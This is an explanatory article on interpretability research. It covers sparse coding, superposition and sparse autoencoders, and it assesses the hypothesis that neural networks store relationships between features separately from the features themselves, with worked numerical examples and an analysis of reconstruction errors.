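# Feature identity and feature integration: do neural networks store relationships between features as separate representations?

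## How sparse coding describes a network's representations

A neural network may hold two kinds of information about its input, feature identity and feature integration. Identity is which concepts are present, such as a formal tone or a mention of money. Integration is how those concepts combine to produce a new meaning or behaviour. Omar Claflin proposed the distinction in 2025 and hypothesised that networks store both kinds of information in the same neurons. His hypothesis departs from sparse coding, the usual starting point in interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks. Sparse coding describes a network's internal activity as a sum of a few concepts, each contributing the same amount whatever else is present.

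### Activations and feature directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Each position in the list is, loosely, a neuron. An activation has a few hundred numbers in small research models and thousands in large ones. Geometrically, it is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

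A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "formal tone". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the distance that the activation moves along this direction gives the feature's strength. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the idea as

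x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation, each d is a feature direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant offset.

Suppose an activation has just three numbers. Let formal tone have the direction (1, 0, 0), let "about money" have the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and let b be (0.5, 0.5, 0). A sentence from a bank's annual report might carry formal tone at strength 2 and money at strength 5. Its activation is then

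(0.5, 0.5, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.5, 3.5, 4).

The money feature is spread across two neurons, so neither neuron alone represents "money". Its contribution, (0, 3, 4), would be the same in a text message about rent, where the formal tone feature is zero.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect a network to represent features as directions, even though its computations are nonlinear. The first is the well-known arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The second is that most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. The hypothesis concerns only how a layer represents its results, so the computation between layers can still be nonlinear.

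### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, yet a language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap can stay small in high-dimensional spaces because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

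The idea had been around for some time when Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial inputs with known features, each of which was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these features through a narrower layer and then rebuild them. A final step, the ReLU, turned negative outputs into zero. With five features of varying importance and a layer of two dimensions, the outcome depended on how rare the features were:

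- When all the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways.
- At 90 percent it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU the network never used superposition at all. Elhage and colleagues explained the difference by splitting the training loss into two parts. For the version without a ReLU the loss behaves like

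Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction given to feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The right-hand sum is interference: it grows whenever two directions overlap. In a purely linear network interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature brings in. A ReLU changes the balance, because it deletes negative interference for free, and a small negative bias before it deletes weak positive interference too.

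In the pentagon, five feature directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, and each feature is read by measuring how far the activation extends along its direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can set the readings for the four inactive features to zero. If features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2. The reading is then 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, but only 0.19 for each of the two active features.

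So superposition works only if such coincidences are rare. When each of the five features is absent 90 percent of the time, and independently of the others, two or more of them are active together on about 8 percent of inputs, and the network can afford to be wrong there. An opposed pair makes the trade plainer still. Two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, and if both are active at equal strength they cancel to zero. The network has bought room for an extra feature by giving up the ability to represent the two together. (Overlap may be more than a cost in real networks, since, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the arrangement of feature directions seems to reflect relations of meaning.)

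Superposition could also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

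However, polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they first appear to be. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which superposition could not occur and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for either of two features, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better.

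### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, but they have to recover the directions and strengths of a real network's features from a large set of activations. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) connects this old statistical problem to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse coding and to a line of studies on word vectors. In one of these studies, from 2015, people had to spot the odd word out in groups drawn from a single dimension of the representation. They succeeded 57 percent of the time with the raw vectors and 71 percent with sparse ones.

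The sparse coding tool most used on language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built the TopK version, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Its linear encoder subtracts an offset from the activation and computes a score for every dictionary entry. The TopK step keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A linear decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that entry's direction, sums the results and adds the offset back. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and offset to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

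The bank sentence's activation was (2.5, 3.5, 4), and subtracting the offset leaves (2, 3, 4). In this example, the dictionary has four entries, which are the two directions from before plus (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder measures how far the activation extends along each entry, giving scores of 2, 5, 0 and 1.2. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the 5 and the 2 and discards the 1.2, which was only interference, and the decoder recovers the activation exactly. With k = 1, the SAE also discards the formal-tone entry's score of 2, so the rebuilt activation is (0.5, 3.5, 4) and the squared error is 4.

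Earlier SAEs used a ReLU in place of the TopK step and added a penalty on the total size of the scores. The penalty also shrinks every score towards zero, which is one reason Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced it. These dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4.

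The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few entries. It does not reward an entry for matching a concept that the network uses, so an "SAE feature" (an entry together with its score) may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. The decoder also never multiplies one SAE feature by another. When two features occur together, the decoder can only add their two directions, even if the network combines them in some other way.

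One way researchers judge the rebuilt activations is to compare them numerically with the originals. The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the error's variance to the original activations' variance, so 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) reports 0.90 for an ordinary TopK SAE on a one-layer language model, with 256 of its 2,048 entries active at a time. The unexplained part is the reconstruction error, which may or may not contain anything systematic.

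The other way is to put the rebuilt activation back into the network and let it carry on. KL divergence then measures how far the predicted probabilities for the next token have moved, with zero meaning no change. If the network originally gave two candidate tokens 90 and 10 percent, a shift to 80 and 20 percent is a divergence of about 0.04, and a shift to an even split is about 0.37. Many studies instead report the fraction of loss recovered, which is the share of the damage caused by deleting the activation that the SAE undoes. This measure can make an SAE look better than it is. The 16-million-entry SAE scored 98.2 percent, yet Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

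### Three assumptions in one equation

The sparse coding equation combines the claims that features are directions, that they add, and that they are sparse. These claims are easy to conflate, but any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

Probably not every feature is a single direction. The month of the year, for example, might need a plane in which the twelve months form a ring. Sharkey and colleagues regard the one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis as refuted. Their version doesn't require features to be one-dimensional, only that concepts combine by addition and that the scale of a concept's vector represents its intensity. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which each concept may form a curved shape in several dimensions and the activation is still the sum of the concepts' contributions.

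Sparsity is the claim that features occur rarely enough that only a few are active on any one input. Activations could be sums of features without sparsity, but superposition depends on it. The SAE does too, because many different sums could produce the same activation, and sparsity is its only criterion for selecting one.

Additivity is the claim that one feature's contribution does not depend on which others are present. Klindt and colleagues tested it on an image network by adding the network's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum resembled the representation of a picture containing both, and ten further examples beat their baseline. But the sum could resemble that representation without accounting for all of it. An elephant beside a ball is also an easy case, since neither object changes what the other is.

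In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether SAE features combine in the way meanings do. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should keep the SAE features for "shovel" active and add new ones. They built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each and found a substantial mismatch, with SAE features for the plain noun becoming inactive as adjectives were added. On artificial data with known features, wide enough SAEs had passed the same kind of test. The result counts against treating SAE features as a simple set. Its implications for the network are less clear, because the SAE could be at fault, or the network could represent "shovel" differently after reading the adjective.

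An account of feature interactions has to drop additivity, and it can keep the other two assumptions. The simplest version adds a term for each pair of features:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢfⱼmᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is a direction that comes into play only when features i and j are both active. If formality and money interacted along (0, 0.1, 0), the bank sentence would gain 2 × 5 × (0, 0.1, 0) and its activation would become (2.5, 4.5, 4). A decoder with only the two original directions and the correct strengths would miss by (0, 1, 0), and it would miss only on texts that were both formal and about money.

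A defender of the additive equation can count "formal and about money" as a feature in its own right and give it the direction (0, 1, 0), which makes the sum exact again. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This reply is algebraically sound, but it could require a very large number of extra features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, a paper from 2026, ranks the quantities involved: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. A dictionary of 16 million entries has about 128 trillion possible pairs. If only a modest number of pairs interact, extra entries can cover them, and the disagreement is then largely about what to call a feature. If interactions are common, an additive dictionary will have far too few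 entries to cover them.

### How researchers regard the picture now

In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related methods the most popular unsupervised way to break a network into parts, but wrote that it was still unclear whether the superposition hypothesis was fundamentally right or merely useful. They thought there was good support for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some concepts are represented linearly, but that the strong form, which holds that all are, had already failed in some models.

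*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from mixing up separate questions: whether an SAE recovers the structure that is really there, whether its features have meanings that predict when they fire, whether the network itself computes with them, and whether they are useful for some task. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. The review cites a comparison in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with randomised weights had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real networks.

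## The dual encoding claim and what "separate" could mean

### What Claflin proposes

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025) describes feature identity and feature integration as two "spaces" of information. Claflin's examples of identity are "Paris", "democracy" and "positive sentiment", and he thinks ordinary SAEs capture such concepts well. His main example of integration is surprise, which produces joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

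A plain sum could explain much of this example, since birthdays are happy and diagnoses are worrying with or without surprise. Suppose "birthday" scores +1 on a mood scale and "diagnosis" scores −1. If surprise always adds 1, a surprise birthday scores +2 and a surprise diagnosis scores 0, so separate contributions explain both scores. But if surprise moves "birthday" from +1 to +3 and "diagnosis" from −1 to −3, no fixed contribution from "surprise" can explain both changes, and part of the score must depend on the pair. Statisticians call this an interaction, and detecting one requires all four cases, each noun with and without surprise.

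Claflin distinguishes co-occurrence, where features "merely appear together", from integration, where they "compute together". "Fire" often appears near both "hearth" and "forest", and a count of which features are active together would pick up both pairs. The count would not show that fire in a hearth means warmth and comfort while fire in a forest means destruction and emergency. "Fire" and "the" constantly occur together without producing a new meaning, while a rare pair may produce one whenever it occurs.

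The hypothesis also offers a new explanation of polysemanticity. If superposition is the whole explanation, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" stores two unrelated features because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Claflin suggests that the neuron may instead be computing something about the two together, such as "fashionable", and that a neuron for "late" and "meeting" might be computing "problematic". The overlap between feature directions, which is only interference under the superposition account, would then hold relationships between features. The 2025 text applies this idea to polysemantic neurons, while the conference version of *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) applies it to polysemantic features, meaning the SAE entries that still respond to several unrelated things.

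This reading fits "late" and "party" better than it fits the best-known real cases. It is hard to think of a relationship between academic citations and Korean text, yet Bricken and colleagues described a neuron that responds to both. Their on-off neuron fits even less well, because it responded to features that never occur together and so have no combination to compute. At least some polysemanticity therefore has another source, and polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for stored relationships. Claflin also concedes that some of the integrations he observes may be identity features that the network does not yet have the capacity or training data to represent properly. If so, the same information could move from one space to the other as a network grows.

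Neuroscientists have a related idea, nonlinear mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to a combination (of a stimulus and a task, say) in a way that its responses to each alone do not predict. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) cites 2016 work in this tradition by Fusi and colleagues when it introduces polysemantic neurons. Anne Treisman's feature integration theory is a psychological theory of how attention joins the features of an object that a person sees, such as its colour and shape, and is a different idea despite its name.

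### Four places to keep a relationship

"Compute together" describes an operation, and a network can perform an operation without storing anything about it in the activation under study. Whether integration is a separate representation therefore depends on where the network stores the relationship, and there are at least four possibilities.

The relationship could be stored in the weights. The activation may contain only a star feature and a coffee feature, which a neuron in the next layer combines. Hänni and colleagues give the simplest neuron of this kind, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 when two binary features are both present and 0 otherwise. The network treats the pair specially, but no part of the earlier activation represents the pair.

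*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls this sort of knowledge tacit, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might look up an explicit rule for how knights move, or it might just have circuits that produce legal knight moves. Claflin's hypothesis is about activations, so a relationship that exists only in the weights does not support it, even if the network's behaviour depends heavily on that relationship.

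A relationship could be separate in the sense that it has its own feature direction. An earlier layer may already have combined star and coffee and written the result, "Starbucks", along a new direction. "Starbucks" is then a concept like "Paris". It is separate from star and coffee, but the network stores it as sparse coding describes, so it is not evidence for a second kind of information.

In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) object that a dictionary entry for the whole compound hides how the network built it from its parts. A large dictionary may also contain compounds that the network does not store. The DeepMind researcher's essay gives the example of a network with three colour features and three shape features. An SAE with spare capacity could learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape, and miss the six features that the network uses.

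A relationship could be stored separately as a **binding in the activation**, which records how features are arranged. A plain sum of feature vectors records only which features are present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates this with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. If the duck is (1, 0) and the capybara is (0, 1), both scenes add up to (1, 1).

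One remedy is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its role before adding. In the simplest version, the animal on top goes into the first two positions of a longer vector and the animal underneath into the last two. The scenes become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so the activation now encodes which animal is on top, which a list of the animals does not. This counts as a separate representation of a relationship, even though the network has not multiplied one feature by another. An SAE could still decompose the result into a sum, with one entry for "duck on top" and another for "duck underneath". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

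Another possible mechanism gives matching identifiers to two tokens that belong together, much as a database links two records. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that these identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, so a dictionary would have nothing consistent to learn. With either mechanism, binding concerns which things belong together. Claflin is mainly interested in what two things mean jointly, so good evidence for binding would support only part of his claim.

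**As a product term.** The activation may contain a component whose size is the product of two feature strengths, as in the pairwise equation in the previous section. This possibility comes closest to Claflin's integration space, which he describes as including relationships that linear combinations cannot capture. The product term has its own direction, but it adds no information because anyone who knows the two strengths can calculate it. Storing it is still useful because the next layer can read the product with a weighted sum instead of combining the features again.

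"Separate" can thus mean having a direction of one's own or being free to vary, and the four possibilities differ on both.

| Where the relationship is | Does it add a component to the activation? | Can that component change while the star and coffee strengths stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | There is nothing to change |
| One more feature direction | Yes | Yes |
| Binding | Yes | Yes, when the roles or partners change |
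| Product term | Yes | No |

The dual encoding hypothesis is true only if the activation contains a component that is more than another ordinary feature. Bindings and product terms both meet this condition, although a product term is separate only in the geometric sense.

### Star and coffee in numbers

The star and coffee example comes from Koromilas and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder with product terms on GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's early language model. One entry responded to words such as "star" and "stars", and another to "coffee" and "tea". The two interacted strongly, and both were active on the word "Starbucks" in a passage about beer brewed with espresso. In the same context, an ordinary SAE had an active entry whose top words were "Apple" and "Google". Koromilas and colleagues count this as a failure to recover the combined meaning, but Starbucks is a company, so the ordinary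 SAE's entry was too general but not really wrong.

A three-number activation makes the difference between a product term and an ordinary feature easier to see. Let star have the direction (1, 0, 0) and coffee the direction (0, 1, 0), and let their product write along (0, 0, 1). With star at strength 2 and coffee at strength 3, the activation is

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) + (2 × 3) × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 3, 6).

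An SAE with entries for only star and coffee reconstructs the activation (2, 3, 6) as (2, 3, 0). It misses most of the activation, with a squared error of 36 out of a total squared length of 49. A decoder with a product term reconstructs the activation exactly, but so does an ordinary SAE with a third entry in the direction (0, 0, 1) at strength 6. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't be used to choose between them. The difference is that the SAE's third coefficient can vary freely, while the product decoder computes it from the first two.

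That freedom matters for an argument by Koromilas and colleagues. They point out that an SAE with star and coffee entries, but no Starbucks entry, cannot distinguish text about the company from text in which a star and coffee merely occur together. This is correct, but a product of two strengths has the same limitation. Suppose a sentence about a film star holding a coffee also activates star at 2 and coffee at 3. The product is 6 again, so the decoder adds the Starbucks component even though the sentence is not about Starbucks. An ordinary third entry could be 6 for the company and 0 for the film star. A product decoder can separate the two sentences only if the strengths differ or if a three-way term includes another feature, such as "company".

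### How to tell the accounts apart

One test is to measure how the third coefficient changes across many texts with different star and coffee strengths. If star goes from 2 to 4 while coffee stays at 3, a product term goes from 6 to 12. If both strengths double, it goes from 6 to 24. An ordinary feature need not follow any such rule. The first two coefficients could also determine the third by a rule other than multiplication, so a fair test should try several rules. For example, the ReLU neuron described earlier would give 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 for the original strengths and 6 after star rises to 4. The test also needs features that vary in strength. If star and coffee are only ever 0 or 1, their product is 1 exactly when both are present, and an ordinary entry for "star and coffee" could behave the same way.

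Texts that contain the whole without all of its parts, or the parts without the whole, are also informative. A product term must be zero if either of its features is zero. The third component looks like an ordinary Starbucks feature if it is active for "the coffee chain from Seattle", where the star feature is inactive, or if it is inactive for the film star with a coffee. To detect binding, researchers can keep the features the same and exchange their roles, as with the duck and the capybara. The activation should change, and in a consistent way across many pairs of animals.

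Editing the activation can show whether the network uses the stored relationship. Setting the third component to zero turns (2, 3, 6) into (2, 3, 0). If the network then stops writing about Starbucks but still writes normally about stars and coffee, it was relying on that component. If nothing changes, later layers may be computing the relationship from the star and coffee components.

Turning up a single feature is harder to interpret. Raising star by hand from 2 to 4 gives (4, 3, 6), which a network with a true product term would never produce on its own, because the matching activation is (4, 3, 12). A cleaner test would raise star in an earlier layer, run the network forward from there, and check whether the third component also rises. A joint effect on the network's output is much weaker evidence of a product term, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear and can make the effect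 of one purely additive feature depend on another.

Rare pairs provide another test, because a general rule for combining features should work on pairs that were not in the dictionary's training data. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". Both concepts might be common enough to have dictionary entries, while the combination is too rare to have its own. Researchers could remove every text with a certain pair from the training data, then compare how well a decoder with interaction terms and an ordinary SAE of equal size reconstruct that pair. If the decoder with interaction terms does better, it has probably learned something general about how the features combine.

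The size of the SAE matters in such comparisons. Claflin acknowledges that part of his reconstruction gain may come from combinations that a much larger SAE could learn as ordinary entries. An interaction model may beat a small dictionary simply by supplying some of the entries that the dictionary lacked.

### Why a code for pairs must be compressed or selective

Claflin's SAE has 50,000 entries, which form about 1.25 billion pairs, too many for a dictionary to give each its own entry. Even if a direction took only a thousand numbers, the directions for all the pairs would take 1.25 trillion, about 400 times the number of parameters in the 3-billion-parameter model he studied. Sparsity helps only to a limited extent. In some of his experiments, 250 entries are active at a time, and these form 31,125 pairs. If every active pair contributed to the activation, the contributions would not be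 sparse.

So a network that stores interactions has to either keep only the pairs that matter or compress the interactions so that many pairs share the same resources. For example, each feature could have a short list of numbers, and multiplying two lists position by position would give the interaction for that pair. Claflin's model uses lists of 300 numbers, so 50,000 features need 15 million numbers. Koromilas and colleagues typically send the pairwise interactions among 16,384 entries through 64 shared directions.

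A drawback of sharing is that if coffee and tea have similar lists, star with tea gets nearly the same interaction as star with coffee, even though no tea company corresponds to that pair. This kind of compression works well only if similar features combine in similar ways.

Theoretical work on small networks shows that compression is possible in principle. Hänni and colleagues study the task of computing, for every pair of features, whether both are present. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the same task and notes that a network with far fewer neurons than pairs cannot compute each pair separately. But it can use the same weights for unrelated pairs as long as few features are active at once.

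In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the activations of the neurons whose subsets contain both star and coffee shows whether both are present. Some of these neurons will be active because of other features, but with sparse inputs the average removes most of this error. For m features, the number of neurons required grows roughly as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 50,000 features, m^(2/3) is about 1,360, but the result describes growth for very large m, and the constants could make the number of neurons needed much higher.

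Every neuron in this construction is polysemantic and helps to compute relationships between features, which gives some support to Claflin's idea that the two go together. But each neuron responds to a random selection of features, so nobody could read a meaning such as "fashionable" from a single neuron, and the information about a pair of features exists only in the average across neurons.

The number of features a network can compute in this way is also limited. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The number of features it can represent may grow exponentially with n. The limit on computation comes from a counting argument. The network must be adjustable to compute any chosen list of pairs, so its parameters have to specify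 that list. A network that makes all the pairs readable at once doesn't need to specify a list, because whatever reads the activation chooses the pair.

Compressed codes also make it risky to conclude that a network stores a property just because we can decode it. Researchers often train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to detect a property in the activations. Suppose that star and coffee are each 0 or 1 and that the activation holds only their sum, with no interaction between them. A probe can still detect the pair, because the sum is 2 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise.

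Hänni and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, in which a linear read-out must come within a small error of 1 when both features are present and of 0 otherwise. A plain sum cannot meet this standard. The linear read-out with the smallest worst-case error is half of star plus half of coffee minus a quarter, which gives −0.25 with neither feature, 0.25 with one and 0.75 with both, so it is off by 0.25 in every case. If a linear read-out is more accurate than this, some nonlinear step has already combined the features.

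Even then, the network may not have learned to store the pair. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights almost always meets the strict standard for every pair of sparse features, before any training. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online discussion, raises a similar possibility for the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two features is present. Exclusive-ors can also combine more than two features, so their number grows exponentially with the number of basic features, and a network could not set aside capacity for all of them. If probes find them anyway, they may be by-products of other computations. Evidence for stored relationships therefore has to show that the network uses them, or at least that training made them easier to read than they are in a network with random weights.

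## Evidence from what sparse autoencoders leave out

Claflin's case for feature integration starts from the shortcomings of SAEs. Even good SAEs leave out part of each activation, called the reconstruction error, and the network needs that part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Marks and colleagues (2025) on how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they removed the reconstruction errors, they severely disrupted the model.

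A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction error may come from a missing relationship between features, but an ordinary feature that the SAE has not learned could cause the same error. The error therefore needs further analysis before it counts as evidence for stored relationships.

### Gurnee's substitution test

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, asked whether an SAE's errors do more damage than other errors of the same size. The test used GPT-2 Small and 2 million tokens of text, and it worked on the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. It had four steps:

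1. Rebuild an activation with the SAE and measure the distance between the original and the rebuilt version.
2. Put the rebuilt version into the network and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions.
3. Move the original activation by the same distance in a random direction, and measure the KL divergence again.
4. Average both results over all tokens and compare them.

The SAE's reconstructions gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random changes, depending on the layer. SAEs of that time tended to make activations too short, but this did not explain the gap, because changing only an activation's length had almost no effect on the predictions. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it was not caused by errors accumulating across tokens. Some reconstructions were no worse than a typical random change, while others were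 far worse, and token frequency did not predict which.

Gurnee listed several possible causes. The closest to Claflin's view is that some features are fundamentally nonlinear. Others were undertrained SAEs, a quirk of GPT-2, and an unfair comparison with random directions.

The last of these mattered most. Suppose that an activation has 1,000 dimensions and that 500 of them have little effect on the network's output. About half of a random change's squared length falls in those 500 dimensions, while the SAE's error falls almost entirely in the other 500. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the SAE's error would increase it about twice as much as a random change of the same length. If the network used only a quarter of the dimensions, the increase would be about four times as large. This effect could explain the whole gap, whatever the SAE had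 left out.

A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested another mechanism, based on the theory of computation in superposition. Later layers may ignore weak signals to suppress interference. A random change affects very many features slightly, so it stays below their thresholds, whereas an SAE's error may change a few features a lot. An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would then fail the test. Gurnee replied that if this were the explanation, the SAE should do unusually badly on every token, but on many tokens it did not.

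Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with a fairer comparison. They moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two other activations. If activations are sums of features, that difference is a combination of real feature directions. Like Gurnee, they found that moving in purely random directions did less damage than the SAE's errors, but moving in these more realistic directions did about as much. The match was close in the sixth layer and varied considerably elsewhere.

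So SAE errors are roughly as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. This resolves the puzzle, but SAEs could still be missing something important. An SAE that omitted stored relationships would also make errors along directions the network uses, so it would produce the same result.

A related experiment is more compatible with Claflin's idea. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up SAE features. Real activations sit on a plateau, where small changes barely affect the network's output. The artificial ones lacked this plateau, even when their SAE features had realistic statistics and angles. However, this may be because they didn't reproduce which features occur together and at what strengths, and Claflin himself distinguishes such co-occurrence from integration.

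### The dark matter study

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, for SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They split each error vector into two parts:

x − SAE(x) = (Bx + c) + r

Here x is the activation, and the matrix B and offset c are the same for every text. Engels and colleagues chose B and c to best predict the error on 150,000 activations, then tested the prediction on 97,000 others. They called the predicted part, Bx + c, the linear error, and the remainder, r, the nonlinear error.

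The linear part was surprisingly large, accounting for about half of the error's variance overall and between 15 and 72 percent in individual SAEs. A linear formula predicted the error's size even better than its direction, explaining 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

The two parts changed differently as the SAEs grew. In the middle layers, for a fixed number of active entries, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error and left the nonlinear error about the same. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted curve for the share of variance that an SAE with N entries leaves unexplained:

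0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

On this curve, a dictionary of 16,384 entries leaves 31 percent unexplained, and one of about a million leaves 22 percent. If the curve holds far beyond the sizes tested, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6 percent unexplained. In some other layers, though, the nonlinear error shrank a little as the dictionary grew.

An interaction stored in its own direction would count mainly as linear rather than nonlinear error, unless that direction overlapped heavily with others. In the star and coffee example, the activation is (2, 3, 6) and the error is (0, 0, 6), so a matrix that copies the third number of the activation predicts the error perfectly. The product is nonlinear in star and coffee, but it is linear in the activation because the network has already stored the result there. A larger SAE could then learn the interaction as an ordinary entry.

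An interaction might not even produce a reconstruction error. If the product lay along the coffee direction, the activation would be (2, 9, 0). The SAE would assign 2 to star and 9 to coffee, and reconstruct the activation exactly.

Conversely, nonlinear error can arise even when activations are plain sums of features. In the bank sentence, an SAE limited to one entry at a time keeps money (strength 5) and omits formal tone (strength 2). If the strengths were swapped, it would omit money instead. No fixed matrix can predict the error in every such case, because what the SAE omits depends on which feature is stronger.

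Engels and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. The nonlinear error fell when SAEs could use more entries at once. It hardly changed when they replaced the encoder with a better method of choosing entries but kept the same limit on their number. Some information may need many entries. Gurnee had pointed out that a token's position in the text takes up about 20 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, so an SAE might need 20 active entries just to reconstruct it.

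Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources: features the SAE has not learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can describe, and errors the SAE introduces while reconstructing the features it has learned. They suggested that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced errors. To check this, they treated SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced errors. The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it may depend on how an SAE's directions are arranged.

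They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its entries were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small but consistent with the model. The nonlinear error is not harmless noise, because both parts affected the network's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

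### Feature splitting and absorption

SAEs can also fail by learning the wrong entries, even when they reconstruct activations well. **Feature splitting** happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrow ones. A small SAE might have one entry for days of the week, and a larger one separate entries for Monday, Tuesday and so on.

Splitting can arise from a single curved feature. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can use only one entry at a time. With 12 evenly spaced entries, the dates farthest from any entry are 15 degrees away, and their squared error is 0.067. With 24 entries, the largest squared error falls to 0.017. Adding entries therefore reduces the SAE's error, even though the circle represents only one concept and no relationships between concepts.

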